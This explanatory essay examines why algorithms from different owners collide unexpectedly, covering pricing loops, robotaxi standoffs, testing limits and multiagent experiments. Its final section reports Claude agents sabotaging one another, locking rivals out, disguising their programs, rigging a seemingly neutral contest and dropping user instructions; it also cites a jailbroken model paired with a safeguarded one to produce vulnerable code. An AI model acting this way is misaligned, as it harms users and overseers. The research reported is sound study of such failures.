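# Why developers and deployers cannot see which other algorithms their systems will meet

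## The problem, and who can see which algorithms are present

Companies, public bodies and individuals run automated systems in shared places such as roads, marketplaces, stock exchanges, power grids and websites. Developers test their systems before release, but seldom against the systems that other owners run in the same place. Often they could not, because they do not know what those systems are.

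One example of what can follow is a minor collision in West Hollywood, Los Angeles, on the night of 27 December 2024. A Serve Robotics delivery robot crossing a street reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct its line and moved off towards the ramp. A driverless Waymo taxi, turning right, braked hard and hit it at 4 miles per hour, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The taxi had no passenger, neither machine was damaged, and both drove away after a minute locked together. A Waymo spokesperson said that the car's software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object. The label was accurate, but it does not distinguish a robot that can drive into a turning lane from a dustbin that cannot. A person was supervising the robot remotely, so the encounter was not purely between two programs. Both companies later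 confirmed that they had been in touch to prevent similar accidents.

An *algorithm* here is any automated system that acts or decides by rule or by learned model. This includes a shop's repricing script and an *AI agent*, which is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through software tools and observes the results in a loop. The *developer* builds the algorithm and the *deployer* puts it to use. Waymo is both. A bookseller who rents repricing software is only a deployer, and the firm that wrote the software may not know which books it prices. A *multi-algorithm environment* is a setting in which algorithms of different owners affect one another. Some of these settings have a *venue operator*, such as an exchange, a marketplace or a grid operator, which runs the shared place and can set conditions for taking part. A street has only a road authority, which makes rules but does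 not direct each car. The other algorithm in an interaction, or its owner, is the *counterparty*.

### The problem as Chiodo and Müller put it

The term *algorithmic collision* comes from *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, a concept paper by Chiodo and Müller (May 2025). It means a harmful interaction that nobody intended, between algorithms that were each acceptable alone. Chiodo and Müller argue that developers often do not know what else is operating where their systems will run, and that deployers may be unable to find out "even if they try". They call this the opacity of the algorithmic ecosystem, also known as *opacity of the environment*. It has three separate parts: not knowing which other algorithms are present, who runs them, or how they behave.

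Their simplest illustration is a dinner that one of them attended. The host came from a culture in which a guest's plate must never be empty, and a guest came from one in which leaving food is rude. Each followed a reasonable rule without knowing the other's, so the host kept serving and the guest kept eating until the author explained each one's rule to the other. Much of the argument depends on this ending, because it assumes that information can resolve a collision. Two people at a table can change their behaviour once somebody tells them what is happening, but the owners of two pricing programs may not be able or willing to.

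Chiodo and Müller contrast their subject with automated military escalation, which researchers have studied much more. Armed forces also hide their designs from one another, but each state at least knows who the other side is. In ordinary commercial settings, developers and deployers may not know even that. Chiodo and Müller argue mostly from examples, several of them hypothetical, and say that they do not yet fully understand the events they describe. They state the problem clearly but do not measure how common it is.

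This problem is separate from the "black box" problem, in which even the developer cannot explain why a model gives the answers it gives, though people easily confuse the two. Either can occur without the other. A seller can fully understand its own one-line repricing rule while a rival has no idea that the rule exists. Everyone in a market can also know that a neural network is there and whose it is, even if its developer cannot explain its outputs. Better tools for explaining one's own model would therefore not reveal which other algorithms are present.

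Collusion should also be distinguished from collision, though Chiodo and Müller are not entirely consistent about this. In a footnote they call algorithmic collusion a separate area of study, in which systems intentionally break rules together, but then describe it as a form of collision. It is more useful to distinguish the two by the owners' interests. In collusion, algorithms reach outcomes that jointly benefit their owners and harm others, such as cartel prices, with or without an agreement. In a collision, at least one owner usually loses and would like it to stop, whereas colluding sellers gain, so none of them has a reason to look for the cause.

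### Why the other algorithms stay hidden

Developers and deployers cannot see which other algorithms are present in large part because algorithms affect one another through signals that don't identify their source. A seller's program reads a competitor's price only as a number, which a person may have typed, a script may have computed from the seller's own previous price, or a learned model may have set. Similarly, the frequency of an electricity grid falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption, but everyone connected sees the same figure, with no indication of whose equipment changed it.

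Chiodo and Müller build a scenario on this, in which several electricity companies can remotely switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances, and each looks for the hour when demand is lowest. They all read the same demand and make much the same calculation, so a vast number of devices start together at two in the morning. The hour that each company had correctly identified as quiet is then no longer quiet. British grid operators already cope with a similar surge when a popular television programme ends and viewers put the kettle on. They can prepare for it because they can read the broadcast schedule in advance, but nobody publishes a schedule for other companies' chargers.

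It is also hard to tell who or what wrote the text on the web. A company that trains a language model on web pages may know what its own earlier models wrote, but Chiodo and Müller consider it nearly impossible for it to identify what other firms' models added. They also note that people often learn only afterwards that several bots were interacting on social media.

Most companies would also object strongly to describing their systems in public, because doing so would give away trade secrets. In the United States, carmakers share details of their automated systems with the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, under voluntary guidance, but this does not tell one carmaker what another has built. Still, a company can disclose that its system is present without revealing the design, and Chiodo and Müller stress that merely knowing which cars on a road drive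 themselves would be very useful, even without knowing how they work.

Secrecy can also hide similarities between systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, that agents with different owners probably use the same common commercial models. These agents may then share blind spots and make the same mistakes at the same time. No deployer can check for this overlap in models unless an agreement obliges the others to disclose what they use.

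Owners keep information about their algorithms to themselves, and no general rule requires them to disclose what they are running. In May 2025 Chiodo and Müller found no comprehensive register of deployed AI or other algorithms. Few standards required anyone to disclose publicly that they were using AI, and even fewer covered simpler programs. Aviation, nuclear plants and self-driving cars have their own rules, but elsewhere almost anyone can deploy an algorithm without telling anyone.

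AI laboratories are in much the same position with regard to each other. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues wrote that no framework "requires or enables" laboratories to evaluate what happens when their agents interact. Even a laboratory that wanted to run such a test would need its competitors' agents and a neutral place to run them.

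Even a complete list of the systems present on launch day would go out of date. In Austin, Texas, Waymo began paid service in March 2025. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, began running vehicles there in March 2026, and Tesla opened its Cybercab to the public on 4 September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). In late October a video circulated of one vehicle from each company stuck on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. The person who filmed it said the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, came forward again and got no further. This account comes from a single bystander, so it is weak evidence of what each company's software was doing, but the launch dates show that Waymo could not have tested its cars against a public Cybercab fleet before March 2025, because none existed yet.

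Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, described the same standoff and concluded that cars trained to cope with erratic human drivers now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. Chiodo and Müller had made nearly the same observation the year before, noting that most training data for self-driving cars came from roads full of human drivers. New arrivals also increase the number of combinations that someone would have to test, since *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Counting only these three fleets, Austin went from no pairs to one and then to three, and twenty systems would form 190. A software update can also invalidate an old test of a pair, even when no new system has arrived.

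The Austin case also shows why the parts of opacity need separating. Anyone on the pavement could have named the three makes of car, but nobody knew how each would respond to the others, and the cars had no channel for settling which should back up.

### What each party can see

No one has complete information about the algorithms present. Chiodo and Müller conclude that, at best, only the deployer knows what an algorithm is doing, and only whoever runs the platform, market or road network knows how algorithms are interacting. Developers, regulators and outside researchers mostly know less.

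| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design of its own algorithm and its results in tests | What else runs where customers use it |
| Deployer | Its own algorithm's inputs, actions and logs; the shared price, load or traffic | Who or what caused a change in the shared medium; the pattern across all participants |
| Venue operator | Activity inside its venue, often by account | The design and goals behind each account; activity in other venues |
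| Regulator | What the law makes firms report; records it can demand after an incident | Systems that no reporting duty covers; most interactions as they happen |
| Outside researcher | Public traces such as posted prices, messages, videos and company documents | Private logs, code and, often, the owner |

The venue operator sees the most, but it can observe only how agents behave, not how they are designed. A deployer knows the design of its own agents but sees little of how others behave. Combining the two views would take an arrangement that neither can set up alone. Reid and colleagues describe two practical results. A deployer with complete records of its own agents can still miss a harmful pattern those agents are part of, and no single participant can evaluate the combined system before release, because it cannot put other firms' agents into its own test environment. A participant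 can instead build imitation counterparties, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but such a test is only as good as its guesses about the real ones.

### One owner, several owners, no common rules

How much of this problem anyone can fix depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of AI agents into three settings, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

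Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. For example, a company's help-desk agent might pass tickets to the company's other agents. Things still go wrong between the agents, but the organisation can inspect all of them, test them together and switch them off.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules jointly, or a venue operator such as an online marketplace may set them. A deployer knows that it has counterparties and has some influence over them through the agreement, but it cannot inspect their agents or logs. Even with a common data format, agents can interpret the same message differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that orders coffee from a supplier's agent, with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer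 means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's side reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have handled the order correctly by their own conventions, so neither has an error to report. The agreement could prevent this by defining the fields, and it could also require joint testing.

In *open environments*, no central body governs the agents. Reid and colleagues say these environments have *counterparty opacity*: nobody can establish a counterparty's identity, capability, conventions or intent in advance, and no authority vouches for it. A deployer may not even know whether the other party is an AI agent. Watching its behavior gives only limited assurance, since a hostile counterparty can behave well until the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be an adversary. This protects a deployer against some attacks, but it does little to help when two systems'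 rules conflict even though neither was designed to do harm.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the second or third setting by choosing to operate there, but their own caution about customer service makes this hard to accept. A company may build an agent to talk to human customers and believe that it governs every agent in the system. If a customer then sends an AI browser or a personal agent to do the talking, the system includes an agent that the company does not control and may not know about, even though the company has made no change or choice.

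The scheme covers agents built on language models and is not claimed to extend to other kinds. It is partly about situations that are not yet common. Industry consultations for the scheme up to mid-2026 showed that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design, although consumers' agents were starting to use company services. But the distinction is also useful for older systems. Sellers' repricing scripts on a marketplace fit fairly clearly into the federated setting, because the marketplace can change its terms. Robotaxis in Austin fall somewhere in between, since traffic law binds all three companies but did not enable their cars to get past one another.

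### Three claims that need evidence

The case for doing something about hidden algorithms rests on three claims, and each could be true without the next.

Chiodo and Müller assert, with good reasons, that developers and deployers do not know which other algorithms their systems will meet and could not find out with reasonable effort. Showing this, however, requires trying to find the algorithms from outside and examining what their owners disclose.

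Another claim is that being unable to see which other algorithms are present causes harm. A bad outcome between two algorithms does not prove this, because systems can also clash when their owners know all about each other. Chiodo and Müller count interactions among advanced AI agents, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues examined at length in 2025, as a special case of collision. These interactions raise the same question of whether ignorance of the other agent caused the harm or the combination would have failed anyway.

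The last claim, that disclosure would reduce the harm, is the least secure. Chiodo and Müller propose registers, alongside licences and automatic cut-offs, but they concede that even someone who could see every algorithm would struggle to predict how they will interact, or to react in time. In pricing, disclosure might backfire. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which sellers' agents settle on high prices because each can observe how the others respond to a price cut. A rule that tells carmakers more about each other's cars could prevent deadlocks, but applying the same rule to shops could help them keep prices high.

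## Why safety in isolation does not carry over: the theory

An algorithm can behave well in every test its developer runs and still cause harm when it interacts with another, sometimes for a reason simple enough to check by hand. In spring 2011, two booksellers' repricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a new copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text, to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both programs' rules by watching the prices, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

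### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million book

A researcher in Eisen's laboratory wanted a spare copy and found 17 for sale. Fifteen were used, starting at $35.54, and two were new, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Of the two sellers offering new copies, profnath had more than 8,000 customer ratings from the previous year and bordeebook had more than 125,000, so a prank seemed unlikely. Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's.

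Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He favored the explanation that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its ratings to attract a buyer. If somebody ordered, it could buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. If he was right, both pricing rules made business sense.

Suppose one seller always charges *f* times its rival's price and the other charges *g* times. If the rival's price stays at $50, the first seller charges $50*f* however often its program runs. A developer who tested the program against any list of fixed prices would find it steady. When both programs run, a price *P* from the second seller leads the first to charge *fP*, and the second then charges *fgP*. After *n* rounds the second seller's price is (*fg*)ⁿ*P*, so whether prices rise, fall or hold steady depends on the product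 *fg*.

| Product *fg* | Example | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.9983 and 1.270589, product 1.2684 | Rises 26.8% a round and doubles about every three rounds |
| Exactly 1 | 0.8 and 1.25 | Stays wherever it started, so one typing error can move it for good |
| Below 1 | 0.9983 and 0.9983, product 0.9966 | Falls 0.34% a round and halves about every 204 rounds |

Two sellers who each slightly undercut the other look harmless at one round a day, because the price takes 204 rounds, or nearly seven months, to halve. At one round a minute, it halves in under three and a half hours and keeps falling until it reaches a floor, if either seller has set one.

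Neither factor is dangerous by itself. Bordeebook's factor of 1.270589 would not have caused a runaway if its rival had undercut it by more than about 21%, because 1/1.270589 is about 0.787. This is a case of a general condition that control engineers call the small-gain theorem. Two stable systems connected in a loop remain stable if the product of their gains, the factors by which each magnifies its input, is below one. Each bookseller knew only its own factor, so neither could calculate the product.

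Chiodo and Müller give profnath's factor as 0.9963, which would make the daily rise 26.6%, but Eisen's post and The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) both give 0.9983. The prices Eisen recorded show that 0.9983 is correct. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91, two full rounds and one further rise by bordeebook give $3,536,674 with that factor, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the next day. With 0.9963, the result would be about $14,000 too low. Ten rounds with 0.9983 from bordeebook's first-day price, about $2.2 million, also come within $35 of the $23,698,655.93 peak.

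The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. A week later The Register found bordeebook asking $956.98 for a used copy while a larger shop sold one in better condition for $197.67.

It's less clear that hidden algorithms were to blame. Each seller could see the other's price, though apparently neither knew that a program was setting that price in response to its own. Eisen remarked that both programs lacked a sanity check. A $200 ceiling in bordeebook's program would have held its price at $200 and profnath's at $199.66, and a seller can set such a limit without knowing anything about its rivals.

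The outcome probably also depended on who else was selling. Chiodo and Müller describe both rules as setting prices at multiples of the cheapest competing price. If they are right, a third new copy at a fixed $60 would have broken the loop, and the same two programs would have looked fine, with profnath at $59.90 and bordeebook at $76.11.

### A seller that learns from its own sales alone

When a seller misreads its own sales data and sets a moderately wrong price, the error is harder to notice than a $23 million book.

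Many pricing systems estimate demand from the seller's own past prices and sales and leave competitors out. Collecting rivals' prices costs money and may be impossible. A traditional defence of this shortcut is that the seller gathered its data while competitors were present, so the estimates may already contain their effect. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines this defence.

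To see what can go wrong, take two sellers and let the first one's true sales be

*q*₁ = *a* − *b*·*p*₁ + *c*·*p*₂

Here *p*₁ is its own price and *p*₂ its rival's. It loses *b* sales for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains *c* for every dollar the rival adds. The seller doesn't know about the rival, so it fits a line with only *p*₁ in it. Now suppose that, over the period of the data, the rival's price happened to move along with the seller's own as *p*₂ = *k* + *ρ*·*p*₁. Substituting this into the true equation gives

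*q*₁ = (*a* + *c*·*k*) − (*b* − *c*·*ρ*)·*p*₁

The fitted slope is therefore *b* − *cρ* instead of *b*. When *ρ* is positive, the seller underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. In the past, the rival's price tended to rise with its own, so some customers who would have left stayed.

Let *a* = 10, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, and let the rival's price always equal the seller's own, so that *ρ* = 1 and *k* = 0. The seller sells 6 units at $4, 5 at $5 and 4 at $6. Its data lie exactly on a line, with sales falling by one for each dollar added to the price, so there is no scatter to suggest a missing variable. But if the seller raised its price alone, it would lose two sales per dollar.

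With zero costs, the seller chooses the price that maximises revenue on its fitted line, which is (*a* + *ck*)/(2(*b* − *cρ*)). If the two sellers are identical and both do this, they settle where

*p* = *a* / (2*b* − *c*(1 + *ρ*))

At *ρ* = 0 this gives 10/3, or $3.33, which is the competitive price. It is also called the Nash equilibrium, because neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. At *ρ* = 1 it gives $5, the price a cartel would charge. A *ρ* of one half gives $4, and a negative *ρ* gives a price below the competitive level, down to $2.50 at *ρ* = −1.

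At $5 each seller earns $25 a period, compared with $22.22 at the competitive price. A seller that cut its price to $3.75 while its rival stayed at $5 would earn $28.13. But the line fitted by its program predicts only $23.44 for that cut, so the program would not choose it. Because both owners gain, this is collusion rather than collision, although neither program was designed to collude.

### Where the correlation comes from

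Researchers disagree mainly about how *ρ* could become positive between sellers who never communicate, and whether it would stay positive.

Cooper and colleagues found that prices could converge to the competitive level, the cartel level, or one of many other points set by the starting conditions, depending on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand. So data gathered under competition does not reliably account for the competitor's effect. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, point out a limit to this result. In the case closest to the one Baek and colleagues study, Cooper and colleagues constructed, for each target price, a three-period history without noise after which prices stay at that target. This proves that a high price can persist, but ordinary sellers might never reach it.

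*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) describes one way that independent pricing algorithms could end up charging more than the competitive price. Each seller in the model uses a bandit algorithm, which tries out several prices and increasingly chooses the ones that have earned most. A firm that cannot see its rival's price also cannot distinguish the rival's effect from random error. The outcome depends on how informative each price trial is compared with the noise in sales. When noise dominates, prices end up at the competitive level. When the trials are very informative, the two algorithms end up trying the same prices at the same time, so prices settle above the competitive level and can reach the joint monopoly level.

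Baek and colleagues object that this relies on exact synchronisation. In Hansen and colleagues' mathematical analysis, sales contain no noise and both firms run the same deterministic algorithm, so the two copies have identical internal states after two rounds and make the same choices from the third. Two shops with different software would not necessarily synchronise.

Sellers' price trials can coincide for more mundane reasons. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, list several. Amazon limits how often outside software can query it and change prices, which favors running repricing programs in batches at similar times. A repricing service may update prices for many clients on one schedule, and a sales event such as Black Friday moves sellers' prices together. A seller that sees only its own sales can't tell when this is happening.

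Light and Wang's model comes closest to the derivation above. Each seller repeatedly tests small changes to its current price and may see all, some or none of its rivals' prices. Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to a point where each seller acts as if it believed that rivals whose prices it can't see will follow its price changes by some fixed amount. Economists call this a conjectural variations equilibrium. The "belief" is the bias in the seller's demand estimate, and it has the same role as *ρ*. When sellers run their tests independently, or can see every rival's price, the bias disappears and prices go to the competitive level.

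Baek and colleagues found that high prices can arise without correlated tests. Their firms start with independent random prices and afterwards always charge the price calculated from the fitted line. If the firms' average starting prices are similar and lie on the same side of the competitive price, the firms all move in the same direction, which creates a correlation that does not fade. With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible starting points lead to high prices. If both firms start from the same average price, they end at the monopoly price when that average is below the competitive price, and stay where they are when it is between the competitive and monopoly prices. In the numerical example, two sellers who first experimented around $2 would end at $5, and two who experimented around $4 would remain at $4. This exact result assumes very small experiments and a very long run,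 but prices also rose above the competitive level in simulations that Baek and colleagues calibrated to apartment rents in Greater Boston.

The main reply is Wu and Zeevi's *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). Their sellers keep adding small random changes to their prices, and their sales are noisy. The fitted slope follows the formula above, with a term for each additional rival and another for noise. The noise term vanishes only if the seller varies its own price enough. If the random changes fade out over time, prices can end up at different levels. In three simulations that Wu and Zeevi ran with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the cartel price and one near neither.

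The high prices depended on both sellers experimenting to a similar extent. When one varied its prices much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level, and the more active seller had more accurate estimates. This gives every seller a reason to experiment more. If they all keep experimenting at full strength, prices converge to the competitive level, but each seller permanently loses some revenue to its own experiments. Sellers who include rivals' prices in their estimates avoid that permanent loss, and in a mixed market they earn strictly more than those who don't. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring competitors is not a reliable way to collude.

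The two results are compatible, because the first describes sellers that stop experimenting and the second describes sellers that never stop. Field studies are needed to determine which kind is more common.

Wu and Zeevi's advice to include competitors' prices also assumes that the seller knows who its competitors are. Light and Wang note that an Amazon seller may compete with other websites and local shops, which makes full monitoring difficult. When small sellers all monitor one major seller but not each other, positively correlated price tests can produce a negative bias and prices below the competitive level.

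In these models, seeing every price leads to competition, while the agents described in the previous section use visible prices to keep prices high. The outcomes differ because Light and Wang's sellers use rivals' prices only to estimate demand, never to punish a price cut.

### Two rivals that look the same

A seller who suspects that another algorithm is present might hope to identify it by watching. Sometimes no amount of watching is enough.

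With the same demand, a seller could face either of two rivals. One always matches the seller's price. The other matches it at $4 or more but drops to $1 whenever the seller goes below $4. A seller that has only ever charged between $4 and $6 would have the same records with either rival, however many rounds it played in that range. Statisticians call such pricing rules observationally equivalent over the prices tried.

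The seller can tell the two rivals apart only by pricing below $4. At $3.75 it would earn $23.44 against the first rival and about $13 against the second, so the only test that distinguishes them can also set off a price war. For a rule this simple, reading the rival's code would show which one it is. If the rival is a learned model, even its owner may not know how it would respond to a price it has never encountered.

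A seller can also get stuck even if it is not averse to experimenting. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a single seller that knows one of two demand models is true, but not which, and always charges the best price given its current beliefs. Its price may converge to one at which both models predict the same sales, and the seller then learns nothing more.

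The same trap exists with a hidden rival. Suppose the seller thinks its rival is equally likely to always charge $4 or to always match the seller's price. In the first case, the seller's sales would be 14 − 2*p*₁ and its best price would be $3.50. In the second, its sales would be 10 − *p*₁ and its best price would be $5. The average of the two sales formulas is 12 − 1.5*p*₁, which gives a best price of $4. At that price, the seller would make six sales and see its rival charge $4 in either case, so it keeps charging $4 and never learns which kind of rival it has.

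### Why testing does not close the gap

For some tasks, a developer can test a system without its future opponents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Roads and markets offer no such guarantee, because the parties share some interests and several incompatible solutions may work equally well, such as everybody driving on the left or everybody driving on the right.

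Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Training each model correctly for its own country therefore made the pair much worse at clearing a path. The experimenters deliberately chose opposite conventions, so the result does not estimate how often real cars would clash.

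In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation", and they knew of no security testing of leading models that covered more than one system. They cite an experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with its safeguards bypassed. Individual models produced the vulnerable code the experimenters wanted in less than 3% of attempts, while the combination produced it in 43%. The experiment involved deliberate misuse rather than an accidental interaction, but nobody could have predicted the combined rate from the individual ones.

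Joint testing faces obstacles besides commercial secrecy. Hammond and colleagues mention that researchers are still working out which chains of events to test for, and that the usual weaknesses of AI evaluations, such as poor resemblance to real use, apply here too. They suggest that governments could help competing developers coordinate their tests, for instance through AI safety institutes.

Even with full cooperation, there would be too many combinations to test. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more. If each owner released one update a month, each update would require retesting 19 pairs, or 380 pair tests a month in total. Chiodo and Müller are somewhat encouraged by the same arithmetic, since halving the number of systems cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter.

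Testing all the pairs would still not be enough, because a group can fail even when every pair in it is fine. For example, three bots on a forum might each post one message of their own every hour and reply to 60% of the messages that the other bots posted in the hour before. Any two of them alone would settle at 2.5 messages an hour each, so all three pairs would pass. With all three present, each bot's hourly output would be 1 plus 1.2 times what it was an hour earlier, and after a day each would be posting nearly 400 messages an hour.

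Xu (2014), in *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, gives a similar result for computer networks under attack. In a network of *n* machines that can all reach one another, an infection eventually dies out if *n* − 1 is less than the ratio of the cleaning rate to the spreading rate. Suppose that ratio is 10. Two separate networks of 8 machines each would get rid of an infection, since 7 is less than 10. If their owners connect them, *n* − 1 becomes 15 and an infection would persist, although no machine has become weaker.

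These counts somewhat overstate the difficulty of the task, because most combinations never occur and many that do are harmless. A carmaker could test against a handful of driving styles instead of every version of every rival's software, though this has the same weakness as any test against stand-ins for the real systems.

Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents that share a goal to become rarer as the agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. If two such agents can talk, one can announce what it will do and the other can adapt, but they still need enough time to do this and have to realise that there is something to coordinate.

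### The same problem in older fields

Telephone engineers met this problem decades ago and called it feature interaction. Different teams and vendors built services such as call forwarding and call screening separately, and subscribers then combined them. Suppose Ann has blocked calls from her phone to a certain number, and Bob forwards his calls to that number. Ann rings Bob and reaches the number she blocked. Both services worked correctly, since the screening service checked the number Ann dialled and the forwarding service sent her call where Bob wanted it to go.

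If Bob and Carol forward their calls to each other, they create a loop. Internet telephony prevents endless loops with a counter that each server lowers by one as it passes the call along. When the counter reaches zero, the call ends. Like the bookseller's price ceiling, this works without anyone knowing what the other services are. But the counter doesn't help Ann, because her call goes through normally and never triggers a limit. Similarly, a ceiling meant for absurd prices doesn't prevent sellers from settling at $5.

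Engineers can search for such conflicts in advance if they have the designs. Jaskolka (2020), in *Evaluating the Exploitability of Implicit Interactions in Distributed Systems*, studies what he calls implicit interactions, which are links between components that the designers did not plan and may not be able to see. The method uses a formal description of each component to derive every possible interaction through messages or a shared environment, then removes the intended ones, leaving the implicit ones. This requires a detailed specification of every component. An organisation might have that for its own system, but a robotaxi company does not have it for its competitors' cars.

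Cryptographers have the most exact results. In secure multiparty computation, several parties jointly calculate something from their private data, such as who made the highest bid, and reveal nothing except the answer. Xu recounts that, under a standard assumption, secure protocols exist for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as each protocol runs alone. Some of these protocols stop being secure when they run at the same time as others, because an attacker can time messages in one run to exploit another.

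An old chess puzzle illustrates the problem. A beginner plays two grandmasters by post, taking White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The beginner cannot lose both games. Neither grandmaster has made a mistake, but each is really playing the other without knowing it.

Cryptographers responded with a stricter definition, universal composability, which requires a protocol to remain secure when it runs alongside any other protocols. Some kinds of safety therefore do carry over, if the developer proves the right property from the start. However, some functions cannot be computed securely in this sense without an extra assumption, such as that most of the participants are honest.

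Software engineers write such assumptions down in assume-guarantee contracts, in which a component guarantees a behaviour if its surroundings meet a stated condition. To combine two components, engineers check that each one's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. The guarantees can depend on each other. For example, each of two sellers might guarantee to keep its price under $100 in the next round if the other's price is under $100 in this one. If both start below $100, both will stay below it.

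The booksellers would have failed this check. Profnath could guarantee that if bordeebook's price is at most *M*, its own will be at most 0.9983*M*. Given that, bordeebook can guarantee only that its next price will be at most 1.2684*M*, which exceeds the limit profnath assumed, for every value of *M*. With a $200 ceiling, bordeebook could guarantee never to charge more than $200, whatever profnath charged, and profnath's guarantee would then hold too. Anyone who had both pricing rules could have found the flaw on paper before either seller listed the book.

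A contract gives no protection if its assumption is false, and a developer who can't see the neighbouring systems can't check whether it is true. The developer could assume nothing about those systems, but then may be able to promise very little. A car designed to stay safe whatever other traffic does might hardly move. A venue operator could instead make the assumption true. If Amazon rejected every price above a fixed limit, each seller could rely on that limit without knowing which programs its competitors use.

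## Experiments that put unacquainted systems together

Theory can show that two well-designed systems may work badly together, but not how real systems behave when they meet with no prior information about each other. The experiments closest to that situation are in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports tests on the company's own Claude models.

### Three agents and one program

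In each run, Anthropic gave three copies of one model a virtual machine each and asked them to translate the same Python program, one into Rust, another into Go and the third into TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine. Anthropic did not tell the copies about one another. It watched each run for up to four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

An agent that installed its own version could later find that something had replaced it. All the models soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. Agents cut off one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. One Mythos Preview agent wrote in its reasoning that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", which suggests that it did not know whether the others were people or programs.

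Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong.

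The 98% figure describes how the conflicts ended, not whether they did damage. In some runs that Anthropic counted as truces, Mythos agents first won by force, then undid the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

A truce could still leave users without what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version performed best. In one of them, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded and abandoned their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, objects that the agents settled a question that belonged to their users. This is a fair complaint about who decided, but with one program and three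 target languages, at least two users would have been disappointed however well the agents behaved. In many of the other truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

These truces are also the study's best evidence that ignorance made things worse. Agents reached them when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, and they often explained themselves in notes attached to their code. An agent that had known this from the start might never have begun the sabotage. However, Anthropic reports no runs in which it told the agents about one another in advance, so the size of this effect is unknown.

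The study also does not show how common such conflicts are. Anthropic writes that something it saw in real use inspired the test, but does not describe the case. The commentary points out that the agents had both full administrator rights and incompatible tasks, which rarely occur together in normal use.

### A crowded queue and a public price board

In another test, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. Asking more often helps one agent as long as the others don't do the same, so competition for the same limited capacity was enough to cause this failure, without hostility or conflicting instructions.

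Anthropic thinks similarity between agents makes such failures more likely. When 30 copies of a model started on a software project at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. Tests on copies may therefore overstate how similarly independent systems behave, although by less if many owners build on the same few commercial models, as Reid and colleagues expect.

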